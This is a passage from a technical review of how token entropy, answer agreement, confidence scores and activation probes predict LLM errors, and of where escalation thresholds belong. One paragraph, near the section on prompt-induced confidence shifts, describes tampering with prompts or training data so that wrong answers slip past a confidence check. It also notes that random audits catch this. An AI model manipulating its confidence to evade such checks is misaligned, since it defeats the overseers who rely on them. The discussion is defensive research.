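Agreement between repeated answers is good evidence of correctness only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. To measure this, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question, and nₐ is how many of them are the answer a. If six of the eight answers are wrong, four of them 12 and two of them 15, C is (4×3 + 2×1)/(6×5), or 0.47. C is 0 if all the wrong answers differ and 1 if they are all the same. The next table gives the average C for the two Qwen3 models.

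| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons. Several of the individual differences could be chance, since only six of the ten confidence intervals exclude zero, but the consistency suggests a real effect. The rise might instead come from the questions, if a reasoning model gets only the harder ones wrong and hard questions lead to the same mistake more often. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The figure still rose in all nine cases with enough questions to compare.

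A system could ask a reasoning model each MMLU-Pro question twice and flag the question for further checking only when the answers differ. When both answers are wrong, they will be identical about three quarters of the time, and the system will accept the error.

But reasoning also makes errors rarer. With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A system may therefore let through fewer errors, even though the remaining ones are harder to spot.

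The AUROC of agreement fell only modestly when reasoning was on, from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 for the 8B model and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other sets together. The 32B model showed similar falls. For the 8B model, AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.72 on MMLU-Pro but did not really change on GPQA. "Never notices" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. Agreement misses some errors completely but was still the best single signal in the study.

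Althoubi also tested whether giving more weight to confident answers could improve a majority vote (self-consistency). Weighting did not beat the plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set, once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. This is evidence against weighted voting but provides little evidence about escalation, because voting compares answers to one question while escalation compares different questions. A score that is useless for voting could still work well for escalation.

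### Repeated runs of commercial models

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measured the entropy of sampled answers, which they call answer instability. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran each prompt five times. The prompts were school mathematics problems, MMLU questions and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They also computed semantic entropy for comparison, but it was in effect the same measure because they grouped answers by exact match.

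The AUROC was 0.64 for GPT-4o and between 0.75 and 0.80 for the other three models. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain because the model made few errors. The figures for all four models are lower than Althoubi's, perhaps because there were fewer runs and the tasks were different. The AUROC was 0.96 on the constraint prompts, but only 0.68 on mathematics and 0.66 on MMLU.

With five runs, the most useful distinction was whether all the answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 9.5% of the 421 cases where they did and in 61.6% of the 99 where they didn't. Checking only the cases with any disagreement, 19% of the total, would have caught 61 of the 101 errors. In the other 40, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times, so no threshold on this score could have caught them.

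Arana and colleagues also had the models retry the unstable prompts with step-by-step reasoning, and reported that accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, exactly what the system would reach if the retry corrected all 61 errors. Retrying every prompt gave 100%. The retry figures need confirming, because it is hard to believe that four models got perfect results when two of them were small and had got over a third of the MMLU questions wrong.

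### Confidence along the reasoning

Running a reasoning model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, but a single run already produces thousands of token distributions. If the uncertainty arises during the reasoning, a score computed there might detect it. This is difficult, according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), because reasoning has no clear boundaries between steps, the steps vary in importance, and a second run may go through entirely different steps.

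Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, avoided the need for step boundaries by using a sliding window. Their method, DeepConf, first computes a confidence for each token from the k most likely options at that position:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ ln p(j)

A higher C means more confidence, despite the minus sign, because when one option has nearly all the probability, the others have very negative logarithms. With two options at 0.99 and 0.01, C is 2.31, and with both at 0.5, it is 0.69. DeepConf averages C over windows of about 2,000 tokens. The score for a chain (one complete run of reasoning and answer) can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest tenth of its window averages, or the average for its final window.

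One use of confidence scores is to improve a vote among many reasoning chains. With 512 chains per question, weighting each vote by the chain's average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which agrees with Althoubi's finding that weighting doesn't help. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings had a larger effect, raising accuracy in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, by up to 14 points. On the 30 problems of a student tournament (HMMT), the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 69.6% to 83.9%. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, fell on the same problems from 92.9% to 88.9%, a difference of about one problem.

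DeepConf can also save tokens by stopping chains early. It completes 16 chains for a question and sets a threshold from their lowest-confidence windows. It abandons any later chain whose confidence falls below that threshold, and stops sampling once enough of the votes agree. Fu and colleagues reported that this used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than completing every chain, with equal or better accuracy. Some of that saving comes from stopping when the votes agree, not from token confidence.

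Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, studied a decision closer to escalation: whether a model that has reasoned for a while should continue. They let models reason in four steps of up to 8,192 tokens each and averaged the token entropy over the first step. If the average was below a threshold, the system accepted that step's answer; otherwise the model continued with the remaining three steps. The main threshold was the average entropy of first steps that led to correct answers, which they say takes only five to ten labelled examples to estimate.

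In tests of two GPT-OSS models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA, correct answers had lower entropy than incorrect ones in every case. If the entropies were normally distributed, the differences would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.87 to 0.92 on five of the six AIME comparisons, and about 0.7 on GPQA. Reported token savings ranged from 27% to 51%, with no loss of accuracy in the main results.

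Those savings are probably overstated. The AIME sets have 30 problems each, and every saving in the main results is a multiple of 1/30, such as 8/30 or 13/30, so the figures appear to be the share of questions that stopped early rather than the share of tokens saved. If all four steps were equally long, stopping 40% of the questions after the first step would save 30% of the tokens. Two of the paper's tables also disagree. The first gives the saving for Qwen3 on AIME 2024 as 43%, and the second gives it as 24%. For the smaller GPT-OSS model, the first shows no loss of accuracy, and the second shows a two-point loss.

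With Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, average entropy barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. On GPQA, it was 0.242 bits for correct answers and 0.255 for incorrect ones, a difference that could easily be chance and would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.55. Sharma and Chopra conclude that useful entropy emerges from the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. One model on one test can't establish this, since Llama differs from the other models in many ways besides its training method. But the result shows that a developer can't assume average entropy will work on a new model.

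### Is it just the length of the chain?

Length accounts for some of the success of pooled scores, and it may do the same for scores computed along the reasoning. In Althoubi's study, ranking answers from shortest to longest gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on the three mathematics sets but only 0.52 to 0.80 on the multiple-choice sets. The entropy of the first steps in Sharma and Chopra's paper also gave better results on most of the mathematics than on GPQA, but the paper doesn't compare entropy with a token count.

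Other apparent signals can depend on length in the same way. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, counting hedging words gave an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. Length also seems useful without reasoning training. On MATH-500, it worked as well for models that had reasoning turned off or lacked it as for those that reasoned. An earlier study by Devic and colleagues credited reasoning training with making length informative, but it mainly used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where ordinary models' answers vary little in length.

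*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested DeepConf's score directly. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 16 chains for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa measured how often a correct chain scored higher than an incorrect one for the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty couldn't affect the result.

| AUROC within a problem | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
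|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens did better than DeepConf's score on MATH-500 and about as well on GSM8K. After controlling for length, DeepConf's score did no better than chance on either benchmark.

This happens because the lowest point of a fluctuating series tends to be lower the longer the series runs, just as the coldest day of a year is usually colder than the coldest day of a week. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly eliminate this effect if each token's confidence were independent of the last, but confidence drifts slowly, and the average preserves the drift. Mallappa checked this within single chains. As a MATH-500 chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window average fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the same tokens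 to remove the drift, it fell by only 0.15.

A small part of the confidence signal didn't depend on length. Confidence changed more rapidly from token to token in incorrect chains, but a score based on this reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 after the effect of length was removed, and combining it with length worked no better than length alone.

Stopping low-confidence chains early didn't help either. On MATH-500, halving the number of tokens by sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy, while the best rule for stopping chains by confidence gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, the difference was negligible.

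DeepConf had little room to improve on the plain vote in these tests. On MATH-500, the plain vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%, so even perfect filtering could have gained only half a percentage point. Many chains were also shorter than DeepConf's window, so their lowest-window score was just the average over the whole chain. Mallappa acknowledges that the results don't show that DeepConf fails with larger models and harder problems.

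### Does it matter how uncertainty changes along the way?

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, proposed looking at how uncertainty changes from one reasoning step to the next instead of taking an average or a minimum. After each step, Zhao has the model write five short continuations that each end in an answer, then computes entropy from those answers rather than from token probabilities. If all five answers differ after the second step but agree after the fourth, the entropy has fallen from 1.61 nats to zero.

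In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, the final answer was right in 69% of the reasoning chains whose entropy never rose, and in 47% of the rest. Chains whose entropy rose more often were less accurate, but the size of the rises made no difference. The total fall in entropy from start to finish didn't predict correctness, because entropy can also drop quickly in a chain that reaches a wrong answer.

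Chains whose entropy never rose were also more accurate than the others in larger runs, by 93% to 82% on the full GSM8K test and 64% to 30% on MATH-500. But only 27% of the MATH-500 chains met this condition, so a system using this rule would escalate nearly three quarters of them. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because three repeats of the pilot with different random seeds gave an average gap of 9 points, compared with 22 in the original pilot. Overall accuracy was 63% in the pilot and about 90% in the full GSM8K run. That difference is too large to be chance, so the two runs probably differed in some setting.

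Chain length was again a strong baseline. In the pilot, ranking answers by length gave an AURC of 0.310, compared with 0.311 for the entropy rule. But at the 74% coverage the rule produced, 69% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 66% when ranking by length.

Agreement among three complete answers did slightly better still, with 71% of the accepted answers right at the same coverage. It took about 830 tokens per question, while Zhao estimates the entropy rule takes about 1,500. The entropy rule might still help locate the step where the reasoning went wrong, which agreement among final answers can't do.

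Zhao also reports that token confidence becomes less well calibrated as the reasoning proceeds, with ECE rising from 0.19 at the first step to 0.31 at the eighth. The formula for turning log-probabilities into confidence gave every chain a first-step value between 0.80 and 0.82, so the ECE there is little more than the gap between 0.81 and the model's accuracy. Only longer chains have an eighth step, and they probably come from harder questions. ECE may therefore rise because the model gets more of those questions wrong, even if its probabilities are no less reliable at later steps.

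### Which findings conflict?

The studies seem to disagree partly because they use the same word for different quantities. They also compare different things, either answers to different questions, as escalation does, or several reasoning chains for the same question.

| Study | What the score measures | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Althoubi, answer-token entropy | spread over possible tokens where the model states its answer | different questions |
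| Althoubi; Arana and colleagues | spread of final answers over eight or five complete runs | different questions |
| Sharma and Chopra | spread over possible tokens, averaged over the first step of reasoning | different questions |
| Zhao | spread of answers from short continuations after each step | different questions |
| Fu and colleagues; Mallappa | probabilities of the likeliest tokens, averaged over a window | chains for the same question |

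A model can be uncertain during its reasoning and certain by the time it states the answer, so Althoubi's poor results for answer-token entropy are compatible with Sharma and Chopra's good results. Zhao's finding that the total fall in entropy is uninformative is compatible with both, since it concerns a different entropy. The failure with Llama 3.3 70B applies to entropy averaged over reasoning. Ordinary chat models' probabilities can still be informative when they answer with a single letter, where Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.82.

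Findings conflict on whether token confidence during reasoning contains information that the length of the reasoning does not. Fu and colleagues' gains from filtering suggest that it does, at least for some large models on hard contest problems, but Mallappa found almost no such information in a small model on easier problems. Repeating Mallappa's length correction on the large models' reasoning chains would do much to settle the question. For escalation, the equivalent test is whether Sharma and Chopra's entropy still separates right answers from wrong ones among first steps of similar length.

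## Why are some wrong answers given with high confidence?

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, not whether the most likely answer is true. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 and "Canberra" 0.02. If the two probabilities were swapped, the entropy, the margin and the top probability would all be the same, so no threshold on these scores can accept the right answer and escalate the wrong one. Sampling more answers rarely helps either, because nearly all of them will be "Sydney".

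*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows why low entropy is still evidence that an answer is right when a question has only one right answer. High entropy limits how much probability any answer can have, including the right one. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the right answer has high probability, but the model's average loss limits how often a low-entropy answer can be wrong. The loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer.

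If the entropy is below 0.056 nats, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.99. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss on that question is at least 4.6. If 60% of a model's answers have entropy this low and its average loss over all the questions is 0.5, at most 0.5/(4.6 × 0.6), or 18%, of those confident answers can be wrong. A higher share would push the average loss above 0.5 by itself.

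The limit applies only to the set of questions used to compute the average loss. On questions about common misconceptions, the average loss may be high, and most of the confident answers could then be wrong.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that semantic entropy and similar scores measure only how consistent a model is with itself, so they can't detect stable errors. This is true of stable errors, but consistency still correlates with correctness when the average loss is low. The paper also reports that different scores flag different answers. For Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, the tenth of answers with the highest semantic entropy and the tenth that did worst on self-verification had only about 15% of their answers in common. Two random tenths would share 10%.

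### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model that has learned a falsehood will probably repeat it no matter how the question is worded. Other confident errors appear only in some contexts. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of error by checking whether the model reliably answers a direct question correctly.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied errors on questions that a model can answer. They kept the questions that the model got right six times out of six, then put an irrelevant introduction in front of them, such as a message in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project. The model then got some of the questions wrong. They measured its confidence by the top probability and margin at the first answer token, and by semantic entropy. For each score, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

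Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the confident side of the threshold, depending on the model, the dataset and the score. When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions under two different introductions, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size, so these errors weren't random. The larger Gemma 2 27B gave wrong answers with as much confidence as the 9B version, or slightly more.

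The study left out questions the models couldn't answer, so the 10% to 40% is not a share of all errors. The scores flagged most of the errors in the study. Asking the same model again without the introduction might be enough to catch the rest, since it had already answered those questions correctly six times.

### When the error rate won't go low enough

Phillips and colleagues examined how confident errors affect a system that must keep its error rate below a set target. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical multiple-choice questions rewritten without the options). Each model answered every question once at a temperature of 0.1, for another language model to mark, and ten more times at a temperature of 1, for computing semantic entropy. Phillips and colleagues used 70% of the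 questions for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing.

Many of Qwen's answers to TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 45 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 300, with an error rate of 15%. If the target error rate is 5%, the system has to escalate every answer.

The paper's clearest example of such a floor is Ministral on BioASQ, where about half of the model's answers were wrong. With the entropy-based scores, the error rate among accepted answers didn't fall below 15% unless the system accepted hardly any. When Phillips and colleagues set thresholds to target lower error rates, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above those targets.

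They summarise such misses as the target calibration error (TCE):

TCE = average over α of |R(α) − α|

Here α is the target error rate. For each target, the program finds the most permissive threshold that meets it on questions set aside for choosing thresholds. R(α) is the error rate among the answers this threshold accepts on the test questions. If targets of 10% and 20% lead to test error rates of 18% and 23%, the misses are 8 and 3 points, and the TCE is their average, 0.055. Phillips and colleagues averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. A test error rate below the target also counts as a miss, so a high TCE doesn't always mean the system was unsafe.

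### Correctness probes

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Phillips and colleagues used logistic regression on the activations at the last token before the answer begins. Training the probe requires questions with known answers, but running it adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. The semantic entropy probe described earlier uses the same activations but learns to predict how much the answers will vary, so, like semantic entropy, it can miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

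The correctness probe gave Qwen's zero-entropy answers widely varying scores, often scoring the wrong ones as riskier. Phillips and colleagues therefore fitted a second logistic regression that combines the probe's output with one entropy-based score. The table gives averages over the four models. Higher AUROC and lower TCE are better.

| Score | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, BioASQ | AUROC, MedicalQA | TCE, TriviaQA | TCE, BioASQ | TCE, MedicalQA |
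|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| The same with the probe | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| The same with the probe | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Probe alone | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The probe improved the mean negative log-likelihood score most. On TriviaQA, that score with the probe ranked answers almost as well as semantic entropy, without the ten extra runs.

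Adding the probe to semantic entropy did much less, helping a little on TriviaQA but making both measures worse on BioASQ and MedicalQA. The paper calls the combination a general improvement and names semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception, but its detailed results on these two measures are no better for BioASQ than for MedicalQA. The effect also depended on the model. On TriviaQA, the probe raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.84 to 0.91 for Qwen, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.86 for Llama and from 0.82 to 0.80 for Ministral. With 150 test questions per set, these two small decreases could easily be chance.

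MedicalQA was the hardest set, and the models got only 17% to 23% of it right. Phillips and colleagues suggest that low accuracy makes the probe hard to calibrate, and here it would have had only about 120 to 160 right answers to learn from. The TCE figures for this set are also hard to interpret. When no answer passes the threshold, the calculation uses the model's overall error rate, even though a system that escalates everything accepts no wrong answers. This is presumably why six of the seven scores for Gemma have the same TCE of 0.657.

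In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, far better than semantic entropy or self-verification. They had no advantage on ordinary questions, as one would expect if probes help mainly where a model is confidently wrong.

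The classifier can be very simple. Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions, averaged them separately for right and wrong answers, and classified each new answer by which average it was closer to. This worked about as well as a trained probe. But probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

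Those probes judged answers that the researchers supplied rather than ones the models had written. A model's own errors may be harder to catch, as they are in self-verification. Probes also need access to the model's activations, so they can't be used on most commercial models.

### How post-training raises confidence

Training pushes a base model towards calibration. Suppose the model puts 70% probability on its answers to some group of questions but gets only 60% right. Lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, so training favours lowering them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that such gaps should disappear, provided the model can predict which answers it is likely to give before it starts writing. Reinforcement learning and training on human preferences reward something other than accurate probabilities, so they do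 not push the model to close such gaps.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy in over 650 experiments, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, training on example responses left calibration fairly good, but further training on preferences made it much worse.

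OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that post-training made the model's calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which cites that report, attributes this to how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score, and training aimed at high scores rewards confident guesses.

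Some models make many more confident errors than others. On medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of about 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Instruction tuning also worsens calibration in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in chat format raised ECE further, to 0.22. The total increase from base model to chat format was 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B.

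Setting a new threshold can sometimes make up for worse calibration. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of 0.5 or more. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more, so keeping the threshold at 0.5 would have left many more errors unchecked.

Changing the threshold can't separate answers that have identical scores. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A program with only these scores must accept or escalate all the answers scored 1.0 together, and the same limit applies to answers with zero semantic entropy.

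### Inputs that change the confidence but not the answer

In self-verification, models tend to be more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same question and answer, placing the answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. The probability of "True" was 0.16 higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn, and 0.31 higher for Gemma 3 4B. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced ECE by 0.10 on average without retraining.

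Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration but not how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so it isn't clear whether the change would help a system choose which answers to escalate. If it doesn't, it is enough to set the threshold with the prompt format the system will use.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question changed the Llama 2 chat model's answers more than the base model's. Asking a question in several wordings might therefore expose some errors that a model repeats when the wording stays the same.

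If harmless changes to a prompt can shift confidence this much, someone who controls part of the prompt or the training data could try to shift it on purpose. Raising the confidence of wrong answers would get them past the threshold, and lowering the confidence of right ones would trigger unnecessary checks. Neither requires changing the answers, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the tampering. Checking a random sample of the accepted answers could reveal it, because the scores don't affect which of those answers are picked.

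### Ambiguous questions

The link between entropy and error is weaker when a question has several right answers. If four answers are equally good and a model divides its probability evenly among them, its top probability is 0.25 and its entropy is 1.39 nats. These values suggest high uncertainty, even though any of the four answers would be right.

Tomov and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores on questions of this kind, using three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They evaluated each score with a statistic that works like AUROC. For semantic entropy, the statistic was 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where questions have one answer, but 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on two sets of questions with several valid answers. For probes of the models' activations, it fell from 0.65–0.80 on TriviaQA to 0.56–0.65 on the other sets.

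These results overstate the problem for escalation because Tomov and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from a reference distribution, not whether its answer was wrong. They estimated the reference from how often Wikipedia links each answer to the question's subject. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, the reference probabilities are 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that puts 0.99 on Elsa is far from the reference, so its low entropy counts as misleading, even though "Elsa" is a correct answer that needs no further checking.

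*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) marked answers as right or wrong, and the scores performed better. Each of its 539 sets of matched questions had one question with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one that lacked the context needed to answer it. The study tested 16 scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives the average prediction-rejection ratio, where higher is better. In the last column, half of the questions had a single answer and half lacked context.

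| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Half lacking context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The scores fell on questions with several valid answers because correct answers looked uncertain, which leads to unnecessary checks. They fell on questions with missing context because the models gave wrong answers with high confidence. The models almost never responded to these questions with a clarifying question. They answered one interpretation, with less uncertainty than when they got a clear question wrong. The study counted every such answer as an error, which is strict because a guess at the user's meaning can be right.

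A larger model may not be able to correct errors caused by ambiguous questions. Nobody can say who "won the championship in 2024" without knowing which championship, so the useful further check is to ask the user which one they mean. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes looking for ambiguity before the model answers, by listing the question's plausible readings. Comparing answers can miss ambiguity, because two different readings sometimes lead to the same answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate measure of ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty, but training its models required questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear.

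### Is entropy still worth using?

A defender of these scores can accept all of this and still argue that entropy is useful, because it detects many errors with little extra computation and other methods can look for the rest.

Much of the evidence supports that reply. In Phillips and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 even for Qwen, the model with many answers at zero. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* found that recalibrated token probabilities were accurate enough for setting thresholds. For example, rejecting answers with recalibrated confidence below 90% should leave an error rate of about 10% or less, and this roughly held across the models and benchmarks tested.

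In Phillips and colleagues' study, semantic entropy required ten extra answers per question. The mean negative log-likelihood required none, but its AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.50 (chance) for Gemma to 0.78 for Ministral. For a model like Gemma, another score needs to replace the mean negative log-likelihood rather than supplement it.

Token-level uncertainty is less adequate when few errors are allowed. A system that can tolerate errors in 20% of its accepted answers may do well with entropy alone. If it can tolerate only 2%, confident errors alone may exceed the limit, and a stricter entropy threshold will mostly remove right answers. The system then also needs a check based on something other than the model's uncertainty. A correctness probe uses labelled examples and a search uses outside sources, so either could flag the wrong answer "Sydney" even if the model gives it every time.

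## Where should the threshold for escalation be set?

The best threshold depends on how large the loss from an error is compared with the loss from running a check, and on how often the check corrects or spoils an answer. Suppose an answer is right with probability p. Accepting a wrong answer causes a loss L, and running a check causes a loss c, measured in the same units. The check corrects a wrong answer with probability r and makes a right answer wrong with probability d.

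Accepting the answer has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Escalating it always costs c, and an error remains if the check fails to repair a wrong answer or spoils a right one:

escalation cost = c + (1 − p)(1 − r)L + pdL

Escalating is cheaper when the expected saving from repairs, (1 − p)rL, is greater than c + pdL. Dividing by L and solving for p gives the rule:

escalate when p < (r − c/L) / (r + d)

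If an error costs ten times as much as a check, c/L is 0.1. With r = 0.8 and d = 0.05, the threshold is 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. The next table gives the threshold for three kinds of check at three prices.

| Check | Error costs 100 checks | Error costs 10 checks | Error costs 4 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (r = 1, d = 0) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Good (r = 0.8, d = 0.05) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
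| Poor (r = 0.4, d = 0.1) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The system should send fewer answers to a worse check. If c/L is at least as large as r, the threshold is zero or negative, so the system should never escalate.

A check can do harm even when c = 0. The good check then has a threshold of 0.94. On an answer that is 97% likely to be right, it would repair an error 2.4% of the time and introduce one almost 5% of the time.

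If the check is perfect, the rule becomes p < 1 − c/L, which is Chow's rule with c as the cost of a rejection. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) applies Chow's rule to a hierarchy of cheap and costly deciders. There, c at the first stage has to include the expected cost of any later stages.

### When is the first model's confidence enough?

The formula uses the same r and d for every question, but a larger model may be much better at some subjects than at others. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for a cascade of two models without that simplification. Counting each error as a loss of 1, the rule is to escalate a question when

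P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

If r and d are constant, the second model is right with probability p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r, and this rule reduces to the formula above.

A threshold on the first model's confidence ignores the second model. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that such a threshold still does as well as the best rule if ranking questions by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by how far that chance exceeds the second model's. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every question.

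The condition fails when the second model is a specialist. Suppose the first model is 60% likely to be right on both a mathematics question and a law question, while the second is 95% likely to be right on the mathematics question and 50% on the law question. Escalating the mathematics question raises the chance of a right answer by 35 points, and escalating the law question lowers it by 10. The first model's confidence is the same for both, so no threshold on that confidence can escalate only the mathematics question.

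Confidence is also misleading when the reference answers are partly random, as with mislabelled data. The first model's low confidence on those questions is justified, but the second model can't do any better, so the check is wasted. The first model's probabilities may also stop matching its accuracy when the kind of questions changes.

Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small model on labelled examples to predict the gap between the two classifiers. Gupta and colleagues later did something similar for language models, using quantiles of the token probabilities. A simpler remedy is to measure r and d separately for each type of question. Suppose c/L is 0.1. If a check repairs 90% of errors in mathematics and spoils 2% of right answers, the threshold for mathematics is 0.87. If the same check repairs 30% of errors in law and spoils 20% of right answers, the threshold for law is 0.40.

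### Starting from a budget

Often nobody knows how much harm an error would do, but the number of checks is limited. If reviewers can look at 20% of answers, a developer can sort a sample of recent scores and put the threshold at the 20th percentile. This requires no labelled answers or calibration, because only the order of the scores matters.

Jitkrittum and colleagues point out, however, that under mild assumptions every budget leads to the same decisions as some cost per check. Suppose the answers at the 20th percentile are right 70% of the time, and the check is the good one in the table. Rearranging the formula gives c/L = 0.8 − 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.2, so a budget of 20% makes sense if an error costs about five times as much as a check. If an error costs fifty times as much, the reviewers are checking too few answers.

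A fixed threshold chosen to escalate 20% of answers doesn't keep the workload steady. If harder questions arrive, more scores fall below the threshold, and reviewers may have to check 35% of answers. Ranking each day's answers and escalating the lowest-scoring fifth keeps the workload constant, but more errors get through on hard days.

### Recalibrating the scores

To use the cost formula, the developer needs p to be an actual probability. Three common methods convert raw scores into probabilities with the help of labelled answers:

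- Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature.
- Platt scaling fits two numbers. It multiplies the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), by one and adds the other.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order, but it needs more labels than the other two.

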